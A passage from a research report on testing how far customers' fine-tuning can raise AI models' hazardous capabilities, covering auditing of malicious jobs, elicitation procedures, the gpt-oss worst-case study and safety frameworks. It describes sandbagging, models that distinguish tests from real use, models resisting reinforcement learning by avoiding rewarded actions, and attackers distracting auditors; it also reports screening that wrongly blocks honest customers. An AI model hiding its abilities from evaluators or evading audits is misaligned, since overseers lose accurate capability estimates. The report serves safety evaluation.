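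Questioning the models was almost useless without the training data, and the standard test of harmful requests caught fewer than one malicious model in five. An auditor that could adapt the test to the data it had read caught nearly half. This is good evidence that a provider should examine the data and the model together.

The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends on allowing a 1% false-alarm rate, which here means one audit out of 100. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%. Results were much steadier when a lead auditor read the reports of ten separate audits and investigated further before giving the final score. This method's detection rate was 49.4% with no false alarms and hardly rose when the researchers allowed one.

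The tests are also small. One false alarm in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five datasets and a real service receives thousands. All the jobs used supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well an auditor would do with RFT. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect attackers to look for ways to confuse or distract it, and they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

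Cost is a smaller obstacle. An audit that used only the data and the questions cost about $1, while the average training job in the study cost $120. Ten such audits would add roughly 8% to the price of a job, not counting the lead auditor.

### Most flagged customers would be honest

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 10 are malicious. Its auditor detects 50% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It catches five malicious jobs, misses five, and flags about 100 honest ones.

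| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious jobs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only about 5% of the flagged jobs are malicious. In general, if a share m of jobs is malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged jobs that are malicious is:

dm / (dm + f(1 − m)).

With m = 0.001, raising d from 0.5 to 1 would increase that share only from 5% to 9%, while cutting f to 0.1% with d still at 0.5 would increase it to 33%. A provider that wants informative alarms should therefore reduce false alarms first. Using ten audits and a lead auditor helps, but zero false alarms in 100 audits is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean falsely flagging about 300 honest customers in this example.

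The provider could have people review the 105 flagged jobs, which is manageable if the reviewers can tell honest jobs from malicious ones. Blocking every flagged job automatically would take less work but would also turn away the honest customers. Some customers already complain that screening has blocked legitimate jobs. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) reports that Microsoft's screening blocked a job because some examples looked violent. Her organisation needed those examples to build a classifier and already had approval to change its content filters. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a clean training file as unsafe. These are the customers' own accounts, and neither company has confirmed them.

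A safety test can also give different results for models tuned on the same data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer wrote that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. An assessor who relies on a provider's screening should therefore record when the provider last ran it.

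Some of the auditor's false alarms were reasonable. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Egler and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes detected this. They counted such cases as errors because they wanted to find malicious customers. The customer's motive matters less to someone judging a capability estimate, since a version with weaker refusals belongs in R however it came about.

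The five missed jobs matter most for the estimate, because if one of them produces the most dangerous version in R, the maximum is the same as it would be without audits. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of passing, an attacker who made three attempts would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing at least once. A provider can reduce this chance by banning customers after the first detection and making it hard to open new accounts.

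### Honest data can raise dangerous ability

Even if a detector caught every malicious fine-tuning job and never flagged an honest one, the provider's estimate of its model's capabilities could still be wrong. Honest customers also make models more capable, and some of the skills they teach are dual-use (useful for good or harm).

The developer in the first section has a model that scored 40 on a test of a hazardous skill, and must add stronger safeguards at 60. A drug company fine-tunes the model on ten years of its own laboratory records to speed up its research. The tuned model would score 65 on the hazardous test if it answered every question. The records contain nothing a filter should reject, the model refuses as often as before, and an auditor correctly reports that the customer is honest. The job should pass every check, even though the tuned model is now above the developer's threshold.

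The checks miss a rise in ability because they are mostly designed to stop compliance from rising, which is c in the formula S = c × a from the previous section. None of OpenAI's 13 categories measures accuracy, a, and the auditor's instructions likewise concern refusals and harmful answers. To catch a rise in ability, a provider would have to give each tuned model a capability test, at least when the data comes from a sensitive field.

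Harmless data from a specialized field can also trigger a detector. One of the five harmless datasets in the auditing study was about the role of proteins in disease, and the auditor gave it high risk scores because it classified the data as containing false medical information. A provider that lowered its threshold to catch more attackers could therefore reject biologists without measuring whether their data made the model more dangerous.

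A provider could instead refuse all training data from certain fields. That would limit added ability more directly, and if the provider enforced the ban, an assessor could count it as a real reduction of R. But it would exclude the customers for whom domain data is most valuable, including the life-science organisations to which OpenAI already offers special access. It would also leave gaps, because training in one field can raise scores in another, as RFT on mathematics did for science and programming.

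The best defence of screening is that a capability is dangerous only if it is available to someone who would misuse it. The drug company's model scores 65, but only the drug company can use it. Approval limits how many organisations can train such a model, and monitoring makes it riskier to misuse one. If 10,000 customers can fine-tune and one in 1,000 would misuse the result, the provider should expect 10 who would. If it approves only 50, the expected number falls to 0.05, even if those 50 are no more honest than the rest.

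This is a good argument about risk, and a developer may reasonably release a model because of it. But the argument depends on how far the tuned model spreads. The drug company may have thousands of employees or build the model into a public product, and someone may steal the company's login details. Approval has to cover these uses as well as the company that signs the contract.

Screening supports a claim about access to a capability, while a capability estimate is a claim about what the model can do. Only tests of fine-tuned models can support the claim that no customer can raise the model's score above 60. If a developer instead claims that some customers can, but that it approves and monitors them, it should report the highest score those customers could reach, so that an assessor can judge whether the approval and monitoring are strict enough for that level of capability.

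## How to test a model with fine-tuning access before release

To find out how high customers could raise a model's score, a developer has to train the model as they would and test the result. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the customers who will have access and the hazardous tasks of concern.
2. Start from a helpful-only model, so that refusals don't hide ability.
3. Match or exceed the training methods, data and budget those customers will have.
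4. Train on data that doesn't overlap with the test.
5. Test on held-out tasks, which played no part in training or in choosing between versions.
6. Repeat with more data to see whether the gains level off.
7. Report the highest credible score, with its uncertainty.

In a hypothetical example of these steps, a developer plans to sell both SFT and RFT on a new model and must add stronger safeguards if the model scores 60 or more on a test of a hazardous skill.

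| Version tested | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 22 | |
| Helpful-only model | 41 | +19 |
| Helpful-only model after SFT | 49 | +8 |
| The same model after further RFT | 54 | +5 |

Refusals had lowered the model's measured score by 19 points, and fine-tuning raised it by another 13, leaving a safety margin of 6 points. A developer who tested only the released model would have reported a margin of 38 points.

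### Customers, tasks and the starting model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed published test of this kind, which was on an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, data from the relevant field and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

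METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and urged OpenAI to spell out what it assumed about the computing power, skill and data of less well-funded actors. METR also noted that OpenAI's definition left out a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. A start-up using a fine-tuning API couldn't publish the weights, but it would be an ordinary customer, so a test for such a service has to cover honest specialists as well as attackers.

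The tasks should include ones whose results could change the release decision. OpenAI's o3, a model close to the company's "High" threshold in biology, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. It had not beaten the baseline on ProtocolQA, which asks for the errors in laboratory protocols, so METR wanted OpenAI to train gpt-oss on data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added some. A gain on the other three tests would have revealed less, because o3 had already beaten the experts on them.

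The gpt-oss study also shows why the starting model matters. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused every question, while human experts scored about 20%. Wallace and colleagues trained a version that almost never refused. With some adjustment of the settings, it kept its scores on general benchmarks. After further training in biology, the model outscored the experts on the biological threat test. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals did not raise its scores. The 19 points in the invented case could likewise be 0 or 50 on another task. METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the training, and to specify which failures were refusals and which were due to lack of ability.

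### How many examples recover a hidden skill

A helpful-only model can still underperform without refusing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* shows how much training it takes to recover such hidden ability. Each model in the paper copied a much weaker model's answers unless it was given the password. Its score with the password was the ceiling a tester could try to reach by training.

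The researchers hid four main skills: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On tasks with long answers, training the model many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

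Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own full capability, even with many more demonstrations. The researchers point out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew about Claude 3 in 2024, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. It also complicates the sixth step of the procedure, because gains that level off may mean that the model has reached its limit, or only that the quality of the demonstrations is holding it back.

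Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one have to use reinforcement learning. In one version, the researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that solved very few problems, which left little for training to reinforce. Starting with SFT on mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer steps, which is another reason to run RFT after SFT, as in the invented case.

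These numbers are for recovering an existing skill, so they don't show how much new skill a customer with 100,000 laboratory records could add. They may also make recovery look easier than it is. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and training methods on password-locked models, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods involving fine-tuning were generally the most effective in that study. A developer who relies on prompts alone is therefore likely to underestimate a model with hidden skills, even before any customer teaches it new ones.

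### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners ran a contest to see whether evaluators could catch sandbagging models.

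In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging. Two were password-locked to underperform. The other three were honest but had odd habits, or in one case an inflated size, to confuse the blue team. One of the sandbaggers, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer security challenges that involved software tools.

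In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train anything. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct solution by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose so much that the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team still got only two of the five right. It ran out of time to train Oak on a security challenge, and the researchers found after the game that this training would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

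Supplying Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so training must have done more than remove the lock. Training also raised some scores of honest models, including a 10-point gain on difficult science questions. Such gains misled a team looking for sandbagging models, but they belong in a capability estimate because a customer could obtain them too. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing underperformance may be more practical than detecting it.

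Their results also show that the training tasks have to resemble the test. Training Cedar on one task usually improved it on others, but Oak gained almost nothing in computer security from training on anything else. Training the models to stop refusing didn't raise either sandbagger's scores, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had more success with this method, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

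Real sandbagging could be harder to remove than a password lock, because the lock is a simple rule and a capable model might resist training. Jang and colleagues built models that kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions that earned rewards, but SFT on harmless examples quickly restored the ability. A developer should therefore try both SFT and RFT, and should not treat a failed RFT run as evidence that a skill is absent.

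### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues further trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from the threshold for extra training to matter.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Public, internal and synthetic biology data, with a web browser | 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal and a web browser |
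| Final tests | Four OpenAI used, four from SecureBio | Professional-level challenges and five simulated networks |
| Gain | Substantial on many tests, partly from fewer refusals | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point higher on one of OpenAI's tests, lower on the other three; similar on SecureBio's | No higher on any test |

The cybersecurity experiment is a good example of the fourth and fifth steps. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on challenges written for high schools and colleges, plus some with no assigned level. It used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

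The model could browse the web, so it might have looked up the answers. OpenAI had o3 list the websites that carried solutions, and blocked them all. OpenAI also blocked pages that contained a challenge's answer or the challenge's name, unless the name was a common term. The researchers saw no cheating.

For biology, they wrote a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates described laboratory procedures they had used that nobody could find online, then wrote questions about what had gone wrong when someone performed a step badly. Writing a test this way is expensive, but it protects against leaked questions better than searching for copies of old ones does.

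The model did better on biology because it no longer refused requests, could browse the web and had gained some ability. It remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested the tuned model with OpenAI. On average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

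Training added little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss chose not to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and it had already had extensive training on such skills. OpenAI also tried SFT on successful solutions from a stronger model, and software that picked the best of several proposed steps. None of these added more than four points. Repeated attempts would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

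OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have brought out the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and lacked some kinds of examples, such as real, previously unknown software flaws. Their software was also simpler than some that other researchers have used to improve results.

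METR's review is the main outside check on the study. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR considers five of the urgent ones implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. It later said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them with METR.

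Without those thresholds, an outsider can see how far gpt-oss was from o3 or human experts but can't calculate its safety margin. In the invented case, this would be like knowing the 54 but not the threshold of 60.

The review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR reports that it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and that its conclusions didn't change.

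### What carries over to a closed model

The design works almost unchanged for a fine-tuning API, because naming an adversary, removing refusals and separating training tasks from test tasks make sense however customers get access. The result is more reassuring for an API than for open weights. OpenAI's team could reward the model for complying with harmful requests, change any setting and use far more computing time than a typical customer. If that team can't push a closed model past a threshold, customers limited to the provider's methods and settings probably can't do so with similar data.

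This argument is weakest on data. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss has access to roughly the same public data as OpenAI had, or less, but customers of a fine-tuning API may have private records. A developer could close some of this gap by paying a few specialist firms to supply data for the test, or to run their own training under supervision.

The size of these gains doesn't show how much another model would improve. Gpt-oss improved only slightly in cybersecurity because of how much training it had already received and which skills it still lacked. A closed model that lacks different skills might improve much more, as the medical coding models did when they learned a code list.

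OpenAI's comparison with rival models needs adapting too. Because nobody can recall open weights, Wallace and colleagues put extra emphasis on whether gpt-oss added much to what people could already download. For a closed model, a useful comparison is with the provider's best model that customers can only prompt. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. Comparisons between models can miss this, so a developer also has to compare each score with a fixed threshold.

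A developer of a closed model should also run some fine-tuning jobs through the service it will sell. The internal test estimates the highest score that training could reach, while the test through the service measures the score with the service's screening, settings and default safeguards in place. If the internal version scores 54 and the best version from the service scores 46, the developer can report both. But it shouldn't replace the 54 with the 46 unless it has good evidence that no customer can get around the controls that cause the difference.

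### More data and the highest credible score

A tester can see whether gains are levelling off by repeating the training with, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, keeping everything else fixed. In the invented case, the SFT scores might be 45, 47.5, 48.5 and 49. Each doubling adds at most half as much as the one before, so a few more doublings would probably add less than a point.

If each doubling had instead added 2 points, with no sign of slowing, the score of 49 would apply only to a customer with 2,000 examples. A customer with 16,000 could double the data three more times, adding 6 points. If RFT still added 5 points afterwards, those 6 points would use up the whole safety margin. A developer who can't get 16,000 examples has to extrapolate the curve to the largest dataset a customer might have, and should report having done so.

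A score from a limited number of tasks is also uncertain. By the formula used earlier for the gene-ranking test, a score of 54 on 200 independent tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 47 to 61, so the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the threshold of 60. With the same score on 1,000 tasks, the interval would be about 51 to 57, which is below the threshold. The developer would need about 270 tasks at that score to bring the upper end down to 60.

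Tests of hazardous skills are often smaller than that. OpenAI scored models on 52 questions from TroubleshootingBench, one for each procedure. If a model answers each question once and gets about half right, the standard error is about 7 points, which is more than the safety margin in the invented case.

Choosing the best of many versions introduces another error. If ten tuned versions each had a true score of 54 and a standard error of 3.5 points, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 59 on average by chance. The developer should therefore choose the best version on one set of tasks and report its score on another. OpenAI did this by using Cybench to decide when to stop and the professional challenges for the final result. If the versions' true scores differ, the developer should not report only their average, because a customer can also keep the best one.

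The confidence interval covers only chance in the choice of tasks, not the effects of better data, a better grader or a bad choice of test. A careful report would therefore give the score of 54, its interval, the curve of scores against data, and a separate allowance for what customers might have that the testers lacked. If the allowance exceeds the 6-point margin, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or sell less access. Selling only SFT would lower the highest tested score to 49 and widen the margin to 11 points, provided customers had no other way to get the effect of RFT.

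### Signs of a failed test

A low score after fine-tuning is reassuring only if the fine-tuning worked. Four failures can produce a misleading result.

| Failure | Sign | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tuning | Scores barely rise even on the training tasks | Try other settings, methods and examples |
| Leaked test items | Gains are much larger on published tasks than on new ones | Write new tasks and block access to solutions |
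| Rewards never reached | The average reward stays near zero from the start | Begin with SFT, easier tasks or partial credit |
| Too small a budget | The score is still rising when training stops | Train for longer or with more data |

A model may score low after fine-tuning because the tuning was poor, even if it has the skill being tested. In the password-locked experiments, the researchers had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't recover the hidden skills, but their other methods recovered most of them on two tasks. A developer can check its own methods by locking a known skill behind a password in a copy of the model and asking a team without the password to recover it. If the team fails, any low scores it gets on the real test are weak evidence that the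 model lacks the skills tested.

Leaks raise the score, and they can occur even if the model hasn't seen the exact question. The AISI contest included tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always answered the same moves in the same way. After training on one winning or drawn game, most models scored close to 100%, because they could repeat the moves from that game. A developer who took that as a gain in ability would overestimate the model. Leaks can also hide a real gain, because a model that saw the test before fine-tuning may start near the maximum score and have little room to improve.

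If rewards stay at zero throughout an RFT run, the model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but never show it. SFT on a few good demonstrations helps to distinguish these cases. If the score then jumps, the model probably had the skill already, and if it climbs slowly as examples are added, training is probably teaching something new. Some honest models gained 10 points from one demonstration, which is a reason not to rely on this test too heavily.

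Testers rarely lack money, since a developer can easily match what most customers spend on a training job. They are more often short of time and specialist staff. The AISI blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time for one short training run, and a company about to release a product is under similar pressure. An assessor should ask how many training jobs the testers ran, how long they had, and whether scores were still rising at the end.

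### Who has had fine-tuning access

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to several versions of the model. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources without human help, and found that it couldn't do so effectively. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model and didn't have access to the final version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these risks.

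Outside evaluators have since received other kinds of access, which can be valuable without letting them train a closed model.

| Evaluator | What it examined | What it received | Who did the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 2023 | Early versions of GPT-4 | Use of the models, with simple agent software | Nobody trained them for ARC's tasks |
| METR, 2025 | The method of the gpt-oss study | A draft paper, details of the data, transcripts, a meeting | OpenAI |
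| SecureBio, 2025 | Tuned versions of gpt-oss | Joint tests with OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR, 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Internal documents, written answers, interviews | Not part of the evidence Anthropic shared |
| AISI blue team, 2025 | Five altered open-weight models | The weights, with permission to train in the second phase | The blue team |

METR's review of the gpt-oss study probably improved the estimate more than a quick training run by METR would have, because OpenAI changed its data and tests in response. METR says in its review of Anthropic's report that it received an unredacted version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Documents and interviews let an outsider check a developer's reasoning, but they can't reveal a capability gain that the developer never looked for.

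The AISI contest is the best evidence of how much training access helps evaluators, because the same team examined the same models with and without it. But the contest used open-weight models that the researchers had altered, so it doesn't show that any company let AISI fine-tune a closed model before release.

When a system card lists METR, AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as an outside tester, the name alone doesn't settle what the tester could do. An assessor should find out whether the tester:

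- had the final model, or an earlier version
- had a version without refusal training
- could train the model itself, or only test versions that the developer had trained
- chose the data and had time to repeat the training

Once a fine-tuning API is on sale, outside evaluators may be able to buy access like any other customer. They can then measure what the service permits, but they start from the released model, with its refusals and the provider's screening in place. Testing the helpful-only model still requires the developer's cooperation, and it must happen before customers start fine-tuning if the results are to inform the decision to give them access.

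## When an estimate must be redone

The score of 54 in the invented case describes what customers could get from the model when the testers finished. Customers' methods, data and access then change, while the threshold stays at 60. A developer should therefore state the conditions behind the score and a date after which nobody should rely on it. For tests that ended on January 1, the statement might read:

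> The highest score on 1,000 held-out tasks was 54, with a 95% interval of 51 to 57. This estimate covers SFT and RFT on the January version of the model, with up to 2,000 examples, by customers we have approved. It expires on July 1, or earlier if any of these conditions changes.

The European Commission's Code of Practice already requires part of this. A developer who signs it must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

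### Events that reopen an estimate

| Event | How it can break the estimate | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning opens for a model tested without it | Customers can now change the model itself | The whole procedure, starting from a helpful-only model |
| The service adds a method, such as RFT | Customers can combine it with the older methods | The new method alone and after SFT |
| Limits grow or approval loosens | Jobs get bigger, or customers with better data arrive | Larger datasets, up to the new limit |
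| A customer beats the tested maximum | The maximum was too low | The customer's approach, on new tasks |
| Someone publishes a better technique | Every customer can copy it | The best tuned version, retrained with the technique |

Access can change soon after release. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, an estimate that assumed customers could only write prompts would have been out of date after 27 days, when Google offered RFT. Cloud partners can also change access, as Microsoft did by selling RFT on GPT-5 while OpenAI was closing its own service. The developer's contracts should therefore require partners to give notice before they open or extend fine-tuning.

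Raising the limit on fine-tuning data matters only if scores were still rising with more data when the tests ended. The effect of loosening customer approval is harder to assess because a new customer may have data unlike any the testers used.

Customers rarely test hazardous skills, so a result above the maximum will usually come from a harmless task. Suppose the developer's team tuned the model to score 70 on a public coding benchmark, and a customer reports 80 with the same tools. The higher score suggests that the team's tuning was weak, though it doesn't provide a new score for the hazardous skill. The developer should first check the result on new tasks, because among thousands of customers, a few will get high scores by luck or from leaked test items.

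New techniques appear too often for a developer to run a full retest for each one. The developer can instead try each promising technique on a small part of the test and repeat the whole procedure only if the gain is large compared with the margin. A gain of half a point would matter little if the margin were 6 points, but a lot if it were 1 point.

### How long a margin lasts

Even if none of these events happens, customers gradually get better at tuning. They write better graders, clean their data and generate examples with newer models. If L is the threshold, S the highest tested score and g the monthly gain from better tuning, the estimate lasts:

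t = (L − S) / g.

A score of 54 that rises 1 point a month reaches a threshold of 60 in six months. At 2 points a month, it takes three. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 points a month after three months, the remaining 3 points take another month and a half.

A cautious developer would start from the top of the interval, 57, rather than from 54. That leaves a margin of 3 points, which would be used up in three months at the slower rate and six weeks at the faster one. If a new round of tests takes six weeks, then at the faster rate the developer would have to start the next round on the day the last one ended.

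Adding a fine-tuning method uses up several months of margin at once. If the developer sells only SFT, the highest score is 49 and the 11-point margin lasts 11 months at 1 point a month. If it adds RFT after four months, the best SFT version already scores 53, RFT adds 5 points, and the remaining 2 points last two more months. The developer should recalculate the expiry date before it adds RFT.

The monthly gain, g, is the hardest number to estimate. A developer can test the same base model again after three months with the latest methods and divide the gain by three. But if each test has 1,000 tasks and the two sets of tasks are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A measured gain of 3 points is then consistent with anything from a loss of half a point a month to a gain of 2.5 points a month. At the higher rate, the 6-point margin would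 last less than two and a half months. Using the same tasks both times usually reduces the error, if the tasks haven't leaked.

Outside review can take longer than this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15 and came out on November 5, 113 days later. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The review concerned AI's ability to speed up AI research, not fine-tuning. But an estimate valid for three months would have expired before such a review appeared, so a developer with a thin margin needs outside reviewers to work alongside its own testers.

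### After a fine-tuning service closes

Existing tuned models keep running after a fine-tuning service closes, as under OpenAI's schedule, so the closure doesn't immediately lower the highest score in R. That score can still rise, because customers can give these models better prompts, documents or software.

It should rise more slowly, though. If better tuning had added 0.75 points a month and better software 0.25, closing the service would leave only the 0.25, and a 6-point margin would last 24 months instead of six. Closure also makes the estimate easier to check, because the developer no longer has to guess what customers might train. The tuned models on its own or a partner's servers are now a fixed list, and it can test the ones most likely to score high. If the developer later reopens the service, even to a few customers, the old rate applies again.

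### What the current texts require

Three developers' frameworks and the safety chapter of the EU Code cover parts of this procedure, but none gives a margin in points or an expiry date for an individual estimate.

| | Customers' fine-tuning | Elicitation | Margin | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | "Enabling finetuning" can require a new assessment | Aims at "the full capability" an adversary could extract | Thresholds in words; one test is a "lower bound" | When a report is "no longer reasonably applicable"; "periodic deeper dives" |
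| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rule | No set amount of effort | No number | Risk Reports "every 3-6 months"; extra analysis for "significantly more capable" models |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | No rule | "Appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | A "safety buffer", without a number | After "material increases in performance" that could undermine the case for safety |
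| EU Code | Tuned versions can count as part of the model | State of the art, and at least a match for likely misusers | Required, without a number | After material changes; every six months for the most capable models |

The most important difference is what triggers a new test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) base this on whether a model is more capable than one the company has already assessed. Opening a fine-tuning API for an old model doesn't release a new one, so a strict reader could conclude that neither company has to retest. OpenAI's framework and the EU Code also count changes in access, which fits fine-tuning much better.

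Google DeepMind's wording could also be read to cover versions of a model that customers fine-tune. The company checks for material changes in capability when a post-training run ends, and decides whether later versions of a model need a full assessment before external deployment. A customer's tuning job is a post-training run on Google's machines, and Google hosts the result. Google could easily clarify whether these rules apply only to its own versions. If they also apply to customers' versions, it has to check each of those for a large gain.

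Google DeepMind also comes closest to calculating when an estimate expires. It sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. In the invented case, with six months between assessments and a gain of 1 point a month, the alert threshold would be 60 − 6, or 54, which is what the tuned model scored. If the rate doubled, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 48 or test every three months. Google DeepMind provides for both responses if faster progress makes its buffer too small. It also accepts that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that its tests should be conservative.

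Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation, keeping a sixfold buffer below each threshold, and testing every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first two rules with general requirements, including one to match the effort likely adversaries would make. It also changed the testing interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and the version in force from July 2026 has none of these rules.

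On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) gives practical reasons for the 2024 changes: one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company also said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Fine-tuning makes the prediction harder. If the buffer meant six times the training compute, Minerva's fivefold gain on easier tests would have fallen within it, but its 67-fold gain on hard mathematics would have far exceeded it.

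Anthropic was right to drop a fixed testing interval it couldn't support, but the interval let outsiders see when a test was overdue. Its Risk Reports now come out every three to six months and cover all publicly deployed models, with similar models grouped together, so a report could repeat an old estimate without a new test. Anthropic's promise to keep to the safeguards described in its reports, or to report noteworthy changes, might help. If Anthropic told readers that customers couldn't fine-tune a particular model, opening that model to fine-tuning would be such a change.

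OpenAI explicitly mentions fine-tuning, but it defines its thresholds in words rather than scores, so it is hard to calculate how far a model is from one. For example, a model is "High" in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. For models that might underperform on purpose, OpenAI suggests using "a conservative upper bound" of their results. The same approach would be sensible when customers' fine-tuning data is unknown.

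AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and rarer, more rigorous "Deep Dives". A developer could use the cheap tests to notice that customers' fine-tuned models were improving, and a deep dive to make a new estimate of maximum capability.

These frameworks are changing quickly. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe, and OpenAI's framework is due for replacement. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November take place when a model moves from research to internal use and then to external release. Those reviews alone wouldn't catch a decision to open fine-tuning on a model that has already been released, so an assessor should check that the next version of OpenAI's framework keeps the rule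 on "enabling finetuning".

The EU Code has the most complete list of triggers. Signatories must run lighter tests at points they define, for example by time, computing power or user access. They must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case that its risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined", whether by further post-training, new tools or better evaluation methods. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. Opening RFT on a model tested only with SFT could easily be such a change. However, the Code's six-month updates apply only to a company's most capable models, and the models open to fine-tuning are usually older or smaller.

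### Who answers for a tuned model in the EU

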